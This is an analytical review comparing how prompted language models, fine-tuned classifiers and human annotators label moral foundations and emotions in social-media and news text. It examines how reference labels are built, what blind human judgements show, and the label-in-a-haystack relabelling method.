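The fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier won clearly in *The Moral Gap*, but much of its lead came from training on the corpus it was tested on. When Skórski and Landowska trained it on Twitter and tested it on Reddit, Claude nearly matched it on care and slightly outperformed it on loyalty.

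| F1 on Reddit | DeBERTa trained on Reddit | DeBERTa trained on Twitter | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Loyalty | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Authority | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sanctity | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The F1 scores are more reliable here than the classifier's miss rates. For sanctity on Reddit, the paper reports a miss rate of 13.1% and a recall of 56.6% for DeBERTa. These should add up to 100%, so they probably come from two different thresholds. Even the DeBERTa version trained on Twitter had an advantage over the prompted models, because it had learned from thousands of examples that one annotator's mark is enough to assign a label. Nobody can infer that rule from a short instruction to mark the foundations a text expresses.

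### The prompts

The studies also differ in their prompts. For *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska avoided wording that might push models towards more or fewer labels. They print their short prompt in full, and they noticed no significant difference when they asked for step-by-step reasoning. *The Moral Gap* compares a simple prompt with an enhanced one but prints neither, so readers can't check whether the two studies' basic prompts match.

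The published error rates suggest that they don't, or that some other setting changed. In *The Moral Gap*, Claude's precision, recall and false positive rate for loyalty together imply that it marked about 14% of Reddit comments. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, it marked 19.5% of the comments that the statistical model classed as lacking loyalty and 91.3% of those classed as having it, so it must have marked at least 19.5% overall. A rule for combining people's answers can't change how often Claude marks loyalty, so the reference labels don't fully explain the gap between the studies.

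The enhanced prompt in *The Moral Gap* stated more firmly that several foundations can apply to one text and added instructions meant to raise recall. Mostly, it made models assign more labels. On Twitter, Claude Sonnet 4's miss rate for sanctity fell from 64.6% to 41.7%, while its false positive rate rose from 9.5% to 21.9% and its F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.50. On Reddit, its miss rate for sanctity fell from 69.5% to 60.5%, but its F1 stayed at 0.33. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, assigned labels much more freely. With the enhanced prompt, it found moral content of some kind in 98% of the Reddit comments that had any, but also in 79% of those that had none.

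The effect varied by model. With the enhanced prompt, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, missed 76.9% of the Twitter posts labeled authority, up from 60.3%, but its F1 for fairness on Twitter rose from 0.36 to 0.56. The enhanced-prompt results on Reddit for Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o4-mini match to three decimals for every foundation, almost certainly because of a copying error.

Skórski and Landowska interpret the misses as a fundamental limitation in moral reasoning. But the miss rate fell by 23 percentage points when the instructions changed, so the misses are weak evidence of such a limitation. They could equally mean that the model applies a stricter standard than the reference does for what counts as expressing sanctity.

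### How much of the gap the rule can explain

Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments express sanctity, and three annotators read each comment. Each annotator misses 55.4% of the true cases and wrongly marks 3.7% of the other comments, which are the error rates *Beyond Human Judgment* gives for the average person on Reddit. All three miss a true case 0.554³ = 17% of the time, so the any-annotator rule labels 83 of the 100. Each of the other 900 comments has a 1 − 0.963³ = 10.7% chance of being wrongly marked by at least one annotator, so the rule also mislabels 96 of them.

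The reference now contains 179 comments labeled as sanctity, but 96 of them (about 54%) are false alarms. A perfect model doesn't label those 96 as sanctity, so it appears to miss about 54% of the sanctity comments.

| Apparent miss rate for sanctity | Any-annotator rule | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 54% | 8% |
| Model with Claude's Dawid–Skene error rates | 52% | 14% |
| Outside person with average error rates | 77% | 59% |

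The model with Claude's error rates appears to miss slightly less than the perfect model because it repeats a few of the annotators' false alarms. The any-annotator rule alone would raise its miss rate from 7.9% to 52%, which accounts for 44 of the 62 percentage points between the two studies. Claude's actual miss rate in *The Moral Gap*, 69.5%, is lower than the 77% expected of an ordinary person outside the panel.

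Skórski and Landowska point out that models assign fewer labels per text than the reference contains. The example also casts doubt on this sign of under-detection, because the reference pools the marks of several people. In the example, each annotator marks about 78 comments and the pooled reference has 179, so every annotator would seem to under-detect sanctity too.

The 54% figure assumes exactly three annotators with identical error rates and independent mistakes, one true answer per comment, and sanctity expressed in 10% of comments. If 20% of comments express sanctity, false alarms fall to 34% of the reference's sanctity labels, and if 4% do, they rise to 76%.

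The example predicts more sanctity labels than the real corpus contains. The scores in *The Moral Gap* imply that the any-annotator rule gave sanctity to about 10% of Reddit comments, and the majority rule gave it to 2% in the original release. The example predicts 18% and 5%. Assuming a prevalence of 4% instead gives 14% and 2%, which is still too high for the any-annotator rule. Real false alarms must therefore be fewer than the example assumes, or fall more often on the same comments.

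The any-annotator rule labeled about 26% of Reddit comments as care. If annotators made errors at the average person's rates for care, about 14% of comments truly expressed it, and a model with Claude's error rates would appear to miss 45% of the comments labeled care. Claude missed 31.6%. It agreed with lone annotators more often than it would have if their marks were random errors, so some of them probably noticed care that the other annotators had overlooked.

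All these calculations use error rates from *Beyond Human Judgment*, so they can't confirm that study's verdict, but they show that nearly the same answers could produce both sets of results. A researcher who regards every lone mark as a legitimate reading of the text would set the annotators' false positive rate to zero and treat Claude's 69.5% as a true miss rate.

### Testing the favourable verdict

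Skorski and Landowska added each language model to the pool as one more annotator, so its answers helped determine the reference labels they scored it against. The Reddit error rates show how much influence this gives a model. Suppose one of three people marks a comment as sanctity, and the prevalence is again 10%. Without Claude in the pool, the probability that the comment expresses sanctity is 31%. It rises to 81% if Claude also marks the comment and falls to 4% if Claude doesn't. If two of the three people mark it, the probability is 90% without Claude in the pool and 45% if Claude leaves it unmarked.

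In both situations Claude's answer determines which side of 50% the comment falls on, so the estimated truth matches Claude's answer. This also happens at a prevalence of 4%. Much of the influence comes from Claude's negative answers. A "no" from Claude lowers the odds of sanctity by a factor of 11, while a "no" from the average person lowers them by a factor of less than 2, because people miss so many cases of it.

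The human annotators also help define the reference labels, so including the model is not unfair in principle. But each person labelled only part of a corpus, while the model labelled all of it and so contributed to more of the reference labels than any one person. Estimating the reference labels from people alone, and excluding each person's own labels when scoring that person, would remove this problem.

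The Reddit percentiles are coarse. Six people labelled that corpus, and each model is ranked against them, so its percentile can take only seven values. The 100th percentile means first of seven and the 86th means second. Claude came first for care, authority and sanctity and second for fairness and loyalty. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick each came fifth for fairness (43rd percentile). On the simpler question of whether a comment has any moral content, each came last (14th percentile). Claude came fourth on that question, with a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 75% for the average annotator.

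The Twitter corpus has more annotators, 23 in all, but Ren and colleagues found that they fall into separate groups with no tweets in common. They conclude that the data can't support estimates of annotators' ability and tweets' difficulty across the whole corpus. Adding a language model that labels every tweet links the groups, but only through the model being evaluated. *Beyond Human Judgment* also estimates a single prevalence for each label, although sanctity is far rarer in the tweets about hate speech than elsewhere.

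Ren and colleagues also provide evidence about the assumption that each annotator has steady error rates. They fine-tuned BERT to predict individual annotators' answers for each foundation's virtue and vice. A version that ignored who was answering reached a macro F1 of 62.6 out of 100. Giving each annotator a fixed tendency towards or against each answer raised it to 66.8, and letting those tendencies vary with the content of the tweet raised it to 72.8. Differences between annotators are therefore partly predictable, which supports estimating a separate confusion matrix for each annotator. But the larger gain came from tendencies that depend on the text, which a single confusion matrix per annotator can't represent.

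On news, the average person missed 55% to 61% of the instances of each foundation, and the best models were above the 90th percentile for care. This is the weakest of the three comparisons because each news annotator looked for only one foundation, so people may appear to miss concerns they weren't asked to find. Even so, GPT-5 mini, which Skorski and Landowska tested on this dataset alone, ranked only between the 45th and 49th percentiles for authority, loyalty and sanctity.

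To check whether people really overlook so much, Skorski and Landowska selected posts where a model had marked substantially more moral content than the annotators had. An independent expert judged the model right in most of them. Because the selection left out posts where people had marked more than the model, the check could reveal only human misses, not how often each side is right overall.

The published examples also show how much the labels depend on the standard for applying them. In one, a Reddit user asks whether the French president, Emmanuel Macron, should get rid of the "Algerian dictator" and complains that France did little for the uprisings of 2010–2012. No annotator found moral content in it. Claude marked care, fairness and authority, explaining that the word "dictator" suggests concern for people who suffer harm. In another, someone condemns a therapist for telling a friend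 what a patient had said. Claude marked all five foundations, including sanctity, on the grounds that the writer treats confidentiality as sacred. The second commenter calls the therapist's conduct immoral, so the annotators seem to have missed something there. But the sanctity label and most of the labels on the Macron comment require inferences about what the writer believes. Under the guide for the Twitter corpus, annotators should balance using weak signals of moral sentiment against avoiding unfounded speculation about what the author meant, so a cautious annotator could leave those labels out without overlooking anything.

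### Majority labels and held-out annotators

In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) compared older models with people, using majority labels from the Reddit corpus. They first removed much of the difficult material, leaving 5,594 of 17,886 comments. They excluded comments on French politics because annotators agreed poorly on them. They also excluded comments with only one annotator, answers given with low confidence, and comments labeled both moral and nonmoral.

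OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with an F1 of 0.55, a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.48 on a two-step prompt that asked first whether a comment was moral and then which foundations it expressed. With a single prompt covering both questions, recall was 0.77 and precision 0.39. Measured against this reference, GPT-4's main fault was marking foundations too often, the opposite of what *The Moral Gap* reports for newer models on the same corpus. For loyalty, GPT-4 found 69% of the cases, but only about a quarter of its marks were correct. The different models, prompts and filtering all contribute to the contrast, but its direction is what we would expect from the change of rule, since the majority rule removes most of the positives that only one person marked.

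Bulla and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with individual annotators. They removed each of six annotators from the panel in turn, built the reference from the remaining answers, and scored both the removed annotator and GPT-4 against it, so the reference included neither one's labels. On comments about everyday life, GPT-4 with the two-step prompt had an F1 of 0.66 and the annotators averaged 0.59, with each annotator weighted by the number of labels they supplied. With equal weights, the scores were 0.60 and 0.57.

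| F1 on everyday comments | Annotators, weighted average | GPT-4, two-step prompt | Best annotator | GPT-4 on the same comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fairness | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Purity | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

GPT-4 matched the best annotator on care and fairness and did worse on the other three foundations. The large gap on authority is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Every recall the paper reports for that comparison is a multiple of one quarter, so the reference probably contained only four authority comments.

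Bulla and colleagues count a label as present if at least half of the annotators chose it, so their reference is not always a strict majority either. When holding one annotator out leaves only two, a single mark is enough, as under the any-annotator rule. Skorski and Landowska criticise the study mainly for the comments it dropped, which were the ones where models and people had the most room to differ. Its conclusion therefore covers only fairly clear cases. For those cases, the study is better evidence than the Reddit rankings in *Beyond Human Judgment* that a prompted model can predict a panel's judgement at least as well as one more annotator can.

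### Prompted and fine-tuned systems

Fine-tuned classifiers keep an advantage on the kinds of text they were trained on, even with scores that don't depend on a threshold, such as the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen text with the label higher than a randomly chosen text without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model with a stricter standard for loyalty than the reference can still have a high AUC if it ranks texts in the right order.

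*MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare a prompt for GPT-4o mini with Mformer, a 2024 set of five fine-tuned classifiers, one for each foundation. Earlier researchers had often asked a model about one foundation at a time. Chen and colleagues asked about all five in a single request, which raised F1 on Reddit from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity.

To find out why, they again asked about one foundation at a time, but gave the model its answers for the other four from the joint request. F1 then rose by 0.09 to 0.29, about as much as with the joint request. They suggest that deciding whether a comment concerns one foundation, such as fairness, helps the model decide whether it concerns another, such as authority. Adding definitions of the foundations to the joint prompt brought no significant further gain.

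*The Moral Gap* also reports F1 scores for GPT-4o mini on sanctity in the Reddit corpus, only 0.12 with the simple prompt and 0.22 with the enhanced one. The 0.38 in *MoVa* may be partly due to differences in scoring as well as prompt wording. Still, three scores this far apart for one model on one corpus are a reason to doubt any general claim about what prompted models can do.

Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, added two more systems to the comparison. MoralBERT is a fine-tuned classifier from 2024 that separates virtues from vices. CHARM, their own system, is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. It learned from 30% of the usual training texts, together with a smaller set of tweets in which people had highlighted the words that justify each label. These are the AUC values they list, most of which come from *MoVa*:

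| Texts | CHARM | Mformer | MoralBERT | MoVa prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter corpus | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Reddit corpus | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| News passages | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Debate arguments | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Everyday rules of thumb | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Rules of thumb about chatbot replies | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Psychologists' vignettes | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

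CHARM and Mformer trained on texts from the first three sources, and both beat the prompted model there. On the other four, the prompted model does at least as well as Mformer. It matches or comes close to CHARM on three of these and is clearly ahead on the fourth, the vignettes. Psychologists wrote each of these 132 short scenarios to violate a particular foundation, so the right label is much clearer than it is for a tweet. The prompted model's AUC is 0.96 on the vignettes and 0.77 on Twitter. Part of that difference probably comes from the reference labels, though tweets are also harder to read.

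The threshold does not fully explain the classifiers' lead. Fu and Rizoiu also calculated F1 after using separate validation data to choose the best threshold for each label and system, which lets a prompted model adapt to a lenient reference. The MoVa prompt still scored 0.48 on Reddit, against 0.66 for Mformer and 0.72 for CHARM. The classifiers may be better at interpreting moral language, but some of their lead must come from learning how a particular group of annotators applies the labels, since Mformer loses its lead on texts that other people labelled.

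More training on those labels doesn't reliably improve a model's scores on other kinds of text. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 50 or 300 examples, it often scored lower on the four new kinds of text than the same model given the same prompt without fine-tuning. With 30,000 examples it usually beat Mformer, but prompting without fine-tuning still did best in 12 of 20 comparisons.

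GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested more recent models on a related task, 500 moral judgements adapted from the ETHICS benchmark. The models often agreed with the majority of annotators. But when both gave reasons for their judgements, the models' reasons were distributed differently across categories such as harm, respect, promise-keeping and justice, even where the judgements matched. In moral-foundation labelling, the reason is itself the label, so such a difference would count as an error.

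## Zero-shot emotion labels, scored against stored labels and by fresh judges

Most tests of emotion labelling compare a model's answers with the labels already in a dataset. Prompted models often get mediocre scores on these tests, especially when the list of emotions is long. But when researchers show people both sets of labels without saying which is which, people tend to prefer the model's. The two methods measure different things, and either can give misleading results.

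### Scores against stored labels

In *From Text to Emotion*, Niu, Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2024) tested GPT-4 on 500 texts from each of four datasets. These were GoEmotions, EmoBank, ISEAR (about 7,700 short accounts of emotional experiences from people in 27 countries) and SemEval (tweets that crowd workers labelled with any of 11 emotions). GPT-4 scored about as well as a BERT classifier fine-tuned on each dataset. It did slightly better than BERT on ISEAR, where each account has one of seven emotions, and had more trouble with SemEval and GoEmotions, where a text can have several.

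*Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. GPT-4 gave the stored label for about three quarters of the sampled ISEAR accounts. On SemEval and GoEmotions, it gave exactly the stored set of labels for only about a tenth of the texts, although these samples over-represented rare emotions and a single extra label counted as a mismatch. Across 42,287 GoEmotions training comments, GPT-4's labels and the stored ones had at least one emotion in common 39% of the time. At least two GoEmotions annotators shared an emotion on 94% of comments, but this is not a fair human comparison because three to five people had the chance to match.

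GPT-4 rated the valence of EmoBank sentences from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a clearly higher correlation with the stored averages (0.76) than BERT's, but also a larger mean absolute error. GPT-4 ordered the sentences well but used the scale differently. It gave only whole numbers and spread them widely (a standard deviation of 1.16), while the stored averages, each taken over several people, cluster near the middle (0.54).

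In *From Lexicons to Large Language Models*, published in Information Systems Research, researchers used the AUC to score GPT-4o and a fine-tuned BERT classifier against trained annotators' labels for related psychological categories. The test was not purely zero-shot, because GPT-4o's prompts could include worked examples and the researchers report the best of five prompts.

| Label | Texts | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned BERT |
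|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Tweets | 0.949 | 0.986 |
| Empathy | Sentences from company earnings calls | 0.944 | 0.922 |
| Positive or negative tone | Financial news | above 0.999 | 0.999 |

GPT-4o's lead on empathy is based on very few cases. The published precision and recall imply that only 12 of about 730 test sentences were labeled empathetic. A refined prompt raised GPT-4o's AUC to 0.950, but at the threshold with the best F1 it marked 16 sentences as empathetic, and 5 of those had the label. A program that never marked empathy would have been more accurate (98.3% against 97.5%).

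For a human comparison, the researchers asked 571 lay people to label four texts each for resilience, empathy and tone. Their answers matched the trained annotators' labels 66% of the time, a figure that can't be compared with an AUC. Part of the mismatch was about what the labels mean. People who scored higher on an emotional-intelligence questionnaire matched the empathy labels less often. They tended to count apologies, thanks and expressions of concern as empathy, whereas the trained annotators looked for signs that a speaker had taken someone else's perspective or valued their welfare. A model given the annotators' definition has an advantage over a person who relies on the word's everyday meaning, although these participants received definitions too.

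The reference labels can also come from one person. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, studied evaluative language in TED talks. Their 24 annotators, all linguistics students, decided whether each sentence evaluates something and, if so, whether it expresses a feeling, judges a person's conduct or assesses a thing. The reference was a senior researcher's labels for 440 of the sentences. Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.79 on whether a sentence is evaluative, and a fine-tuned model reached 0.77 on the three categories. Imamovic and colleagues conclude that the models did best when scored against the senior researcher's labels, while the students didn't reach high agreement. The students' kappa with each other on whether a sentence is evaluative exceeded 0.5 in only four of eleven subject areas.

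The contrast is weaker than it looks, because if half the sentences are evaluative, a kappa of 0.51 between two students corresponds to an F1 of about 0.76, close to the model's 0.79. Imamovic and colleagues also chose their prompt by testing candidates against the senior researcher's labels, and most of the students were labelling in a foreign language. On talks about entertainment, the students agreed well with each other and poorly with the senior researcher, which the researchers take as a sign that the students made the same mistakes. It isn't always obvious that a student was wrong, though. The senior researcher and one student labelled the sentence "We have knowledge" as a positive assessment, while the other student called it neutral. The researchers suggest that the second student was tired or not concentrating, but a neutral reading seems at least as defensible.

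Bojić and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Large Language Models and Human Annotators in Latent Content Analysis*, had 33 people and several models rate 100 texts for sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm, and measured agreement within each group. The models agreed with one another about emotional intensity more than the people did, but the people gave higher ratings. Agreement on sarcasm was poor within both groups. The models' greater agreement on intensity doesn't show that their lower ratings are correct.

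### Whose emotion a label describes

"The emotion in this text" can mean what the writer felt, what a reader perceives, or what a reader thinks most people would perceive. These can differ and all be correct. Someone who posts "I finally handed in my notice today" may have felt frightened, while a reader who once left a bad job may perceive relief but think most people would perceive pride.

They also need to be checked in different ways. Only the writer can say what the writer felt, and a text may not contain enough information for anyone else to work it out. A reader's perception has no outside answer to check it against, although a reader can still misunderstand a word or click the wrong button. A claim about what most people would perceive is a prediction that a survey can test.

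The labels in these datasets measure different things. ISEAR's labels come from the writers, who described times they had felt a given emotion. GoEmotions and SemEval use votes to combine other people's guesses about what the writer felt. EmoBank's reader ratings are predictions of how a text would make an average reader feel, not of which emotions people perceive in it.

The question in a prompt doesn't always match what the reference labels measure. Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4 which emotions the writer expressed, but scoring its answers against labels that annotators had chosen by vote rewarded it for predicting what most annotators would choose. For EmoBank, they asked about the valence of the expressed emotion but scored its answers against the reader ratings. On texts such as the World Cup headline, where writer and reader may feel differently, GPT-4 could lose points for answering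 the question it was asked.

In the 2025 study, GPT-4 answered "sadness" for 260 ISEAR accounts whose writers had reported anger, but "anger" for only 27 whose writers had reported sadness. Some of the events that angered the writers may look sad to a reader.

### When the writer supplies the label

In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test from emotions that writers reported themselves. Their dataset, EXPRESS, contains 33,679 Reddit posts averaging 259 words. They searched for phrases such as "I feel" or "I am" followed by one of 271 emotion words, and found 251 of those words. They blanked out the emotion word in each post and asked models to restore it. For example, they removed "afraid" from a post by someone who had been given a film role and worried that the director would discover their lack of acting experience.

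Shu and colleagues scored the answers in three ways. The strictest requires the exact word. A more lenient one uses a lexicon that marks each word as linked or not linked to eight basic emotions and to positive and negative sentiment, and requires all ten marks to match. "Angry" and "furious" have the same ten marks, so either counts as a match for the other. The most lenient is an F1 over the ten marks, which gives partial credit and would be 0.32 for random marks.

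| Model, without examples | Exact word | All ten marks | F1 over the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 38.8% | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa | 31.8% | 36.9% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 26.4% | 33.8% | 0.68 |
| Flan-T5 large | 5.1% | 9.7% | 0.43 |

RoBERTa, a small 2019 model with about 125 million parameters, was trained to fill in missing words, and it matches GPT-4o on exact words. This suggests that the exact-word score depends heavily on knowing which words people tend to type. Many of the large models' errors are near misses, such as "grateful" for "thankful" or "afraid" for "terrified". These models also overused "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "frustrated", while writers more often chose plain words such as "happy", "scared", "sad" and "tired".

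Near misses don't explain all of GPT-4o's errors, because it still got at least one of the ten marks wrong for 61% of the missing words. Shu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the complete version of 1,000 posts, which averaged about 1,000 words longer than the excerpts, but its exact-word score barely changed, going from 34.8% to 34.6%.

When the writer's own word is the correct answer, disagreement among annotators no longer limits the score, but the information in the post does. Shu and colleagues didn't measure how often people can restore the missing word, and they acknowledge that people may be unable to predict some of the words. GPT-4o's 31% is therefore evidence that writers' own words are hard to recover, but it doesn't show that a human reader would do better.

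A smaller experiment suggests that readers might not prefer the writer's own word to GPT-4o's. Shu and colleagues took 213 posts on which GPT-4o's word, chosen this time with four similar posts as examples, differed from the writer's in at least one of the ten marks. Three emotion experts saw both words without knowing their source and chose the one that fitted better. By majority vote, GPT-4o's word won 97 times and the writer's 89 times. The experts found both equally fitting in 5 cases and reached no majority in 22. The writer's word won 48% of the cases with a winner, close to the 50% expected by chance.

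The experts had low agreement (Fleiss' kappa = 0.21). When they preferred the writer's word, they most often said that it suited other details in the post. When they preferred GPT-4o's word, they more often said that it was specific or closer to the textbook definition of an emotion. GPT-4o may therefore sometimes miss clues that a careful reader notices, even though its word looks just as good overall.

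### Asking fresh judges

Niu and colleagues used this kind of blind comparison to question the stored labels. In both of their studies, new judges saw a text with GPT-4's labels and the dataset's stored labels, without being told which was which, and chose the labels that better described the emotion.

| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 4 university students | 59 native speakers of American English, recruited online |
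| Texts compared | Those on which the two sources had no emotion in common | 990 texts on which the sources differed at all |
| Choices for GPT-4, ISEAR | 62.3% | 60.7% |
| Choices for GPT-4, SemEval | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Choices for GPT-4, GoEmotions | 71.1% | 66.4% |

Judges in the 2025 study chose GPT-4's labels 62% of the time overall, and 53 of the 59 judges chose them more often than the stored labels. The judges also rated, from 1 to 7, how accurately each set of labels reflected the writer's emotion. They gave the stored labels a 3 or lower in 24.3% of ratings and GPT-4's in 15.1%. They called the stored labels totally accurate in 19.2% of ratings and GPT-4's in 29.8%.

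These percentages cover only the texts on which the two sources disagreed, so they don't mean that GPT-4 does better on 62% of all texts. They help explain why GPT-4 looks worse against stored labels. That method counts every difference as GPT-4's mistake, but the judges usually decided that the stored label was wrong.

Niu and colleagues suspect that long label lists wear annotators out, which would fit the larger preference for GPT-4 on GoEmotions. Judges who compare two finished answers don't have to search a list. To test the effect of list length, the researchers asked new annotators to label 486 GoEmotions comments. With 30 labels to choose from, people took 25 seconds per comment, and the average Jaccard score between two annotators was 0.20. With 11 labels, they took 18 seconds and the score rose to 0.29, but they felt restricted by the options on a third of the comments.

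The judges' preference for GPT-4 on GoEmotions may also partly reflect an American reading of the comments. The dataset's annotators were English speakers in India, while the judges were Americans, who may recognise more of the slang and references on Reddit.

The judges often disagreed. When all three judges of a text said they could confidently describe its emotion, they all preferred the same source only 40.5% of the time. If each judge had ignored the text and picked GPT-4 at random 62% of the time, all three would still have agreed 29% of the time (0.62³ + 0.38³). The average preference is reliable because it rests on 2,948 evaluations, but a single vote is weak evidence of which label suits a particular text.

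### The trouble with approving a label afterwards

People easily approve a plausible label once someone has proposed it, even if they would never have thought of it themselves. A judge who accepted "disappointment" might have accepted "sadness" just as readily. In that case, the judges' approval would show only that GPT-4 avoids implausible labels.

Niu and colleagues' design partly answers this objection. The judges saw both labels together, without their sources, so a general readiness to approve would help the stored label as much as GPT-4's. But judges may still favor the model's labels. A model that tends to give the most typical reading will rarely surprise a judge. When an annotator notices something unusual in a text, the label doesn't include the reasoning behind it, and a judge who doesn't reconstruct that reasoning will reject the label.

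The stored ISEAR label is the emotion the writer reported, yet judges rating how well each label reflected the writer's emotion preferred GPT-4's answer 60.7% of the time. Some ISEAR accounts may be too short to convey the feeling, or their writers may have filled in the survey carelessly. Otherwise, the judges were preferring an emotion the writer hadn't named to the one the writer had. The experts who judged EXPRESS posts were no better at recognising the writer's own word. Blind preference therefore can't establish that a model identifies writers' emotions correctly, although it can show that other readers find its labels convincing.

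Better evidence comes from people who label without seeing a model's answer. In the 2025 study, Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to keep every one of 30 emotions that might be present in each comment, which removed more than 70% of the options. Separate annotators had labelled the same comments from the full list, and GPT-4 kept 90% of the labels that at least two of them agreed on. Keeping 30% of the options at random would have captured about 30% of those labels. GPT-4 evidently has a good idea of which emotions people might see in a comment. This result doesn't show that it can pick the best ones from its shortlist, because the test didn't penalise it for keeping too many.

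Niu and colleagues also tried using GPT-4 to clean the GoEmotions training data. They dropped every comment on which GPT-4 and the stored labels had no emotion in common, which left 16,592 of the 42,287 comments. A BERT classifier trained on these had an F1 of 0.44 on the original test set, compared with 0.47 after training on all the data. Training on a random selection of the same size also gave 0.44. Average recall across emotions was higher with the filtered data (0.50) than with the full set (0.47). This kind of filter discards unusual readings along with mistakes, because either can disagree completely with GPT-4.

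### Label-in-a-haystack

Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, try to flag only labels that a model finds hard to accept even after seeing them. Their method, label-in-a-haystack, works as follows:

1. The prompt opens with an ordinary instruction to classify texts by emotion or moral foundation, and lists the permitted labels.
2. A series of labelled examples follows, between 5 and 75 in the experiments. One of them is the text under examination, together with its stored label.
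3. The same text appears again at the end, this time without a label, and the model has to classify it.
4. If the model repeats the stored label, the label passes. If it answers differently, the researchers treat the stored label as suspect and the model's answer as a proposed correction.

The model could easily copy the stored label from the prompt, but it isn't instructed to. Suppose the text is "But guess what? I'm sober" and the stored label is "joy". A model that would have answered "optimism" on its own will probably repeat "joy", because the example makes an already plausible label more likely. If the stored label is "disgust", the model's prior expectations may outweigh the example, so that it answers "joy" or "optimism" instead. The method relies on the influence of these prior expectations, called the task prior, which is a nuisance in ordinary prompting.

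Chochlakis and colleagues first checked whether models meet the method's requirements. A model should repeat most stored labels and reject most random ones. When it receives a random label, its answer should be closer to the stored label, which it hasn't seen, than to the random one. On SemEval, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and the larger Llama 3 model met all three requirements. Smaller models copied almost any label they were given. On GoEmotions, with its emotions grouped into seven classes, even GPT-4o mini accepted many random labels. The moral-foundation labels of the Reddit corpus were harder still, and in some settings models repeated random labels more often than stored ones. The researchers suspect this happened because many comments in that corpus have no moral label, while each random answer contained at least one.

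They then asked six colleagues, all male student researchers in their twenties, whether stored labels were reasonable. Where a model had failed to repeat the label, the colleagues also chose between the stored label and the proposed correction.

| Model and dataset | Repeated labels that people found reasonable | Rejected labels that people found reasonable | Corrections that people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
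| GPT-4, SemEval | 25 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 41 of 56 |
| GPT-4o mini, SemEval | 42 of 60 | 12 of 39 | 31 of 39 |
| GPT-4o mini, GoEmotions | 28 of 37 | 6 of 23 | 25 of 26 |
| GPT-3.5, SemEval | 23 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 38 of 60 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters), SemEval | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 26 of 38 |

GPT-4 separated reasonable labels from unreasonable ones well, and GPT-4o mini did so fairly well. About half of the labels that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 rejected were ones people found reasonable. Asking GPT-4o mini directly whether a label is reasonable worked about as well as label-in-a-haystack on SemEval, where people accepted 34 of the 40 labels it approved and 17 of the 40 it rejected. The direct question worked less well than label-in-a-haystack on GoEmotions, where people accepted 30 of the 40 approved labels and 21 of the 40 rejected ones.

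As a control, Chochlakis and colleagues also had people compare stored SemEval labels with GPT-4's ordinary predictions, made from examples that didn't include the text being labeled. People preferred the prediction 28 times and the stored label 32 times. If they approved any plausible answer from a model, GPT-4 should have won here too. The result differs from the preference for GPT-4 that Niu and colleagues found on the same dataset, but 60 comparisons are too few to rule out their 2025 figure of 58%.

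The corrections barely improved classifiers. When Chochlakis and colleagues applied them to all of the data, the F1 of a BERT-based classifier rose from 0.689 to 0.692 on SemEval and from 0.652 to 0.653 on GoEmotions. When they corrected only the training labels and kept the original test labels, the scores fell to 0.680 and 0.642. F1 therefore rose only when the method had also changed the test labels. This doesn't prove that the corrections are bad, since a classifier trained on corrected labels would naturally do worse on uncorrected ones, but it leaves the six colleagues' judgements as the main evidence for them.

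### Telling an error from a minority reading

Chochlakis and colleagues call a label reasonable if someone who would have chosen differently can still accept the reasoning that leads to it. By this standard, the method should accept both "fairness" and "purity" for the sentence calling abortion reprehensible, and reject "degradation" for "no justice, no peace".

To test whether different points of view were respected, the researchers replaced the combined labels in the prompt with individual annotators' labels. Most models repeated different annotators' labels at similarly high rates, even though some pairs of annotators differed widely (a Jaccard score as low as 0.43 on GoEmotions). The models rejected the combined labels more often than the individual ones. Voting can produce a set of emotions that nobody chose. For example, if one person marks anger and disgust, another disgust and fear,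 and a third anger and fear, each emotion gets two votes, so the majority label contains all three.

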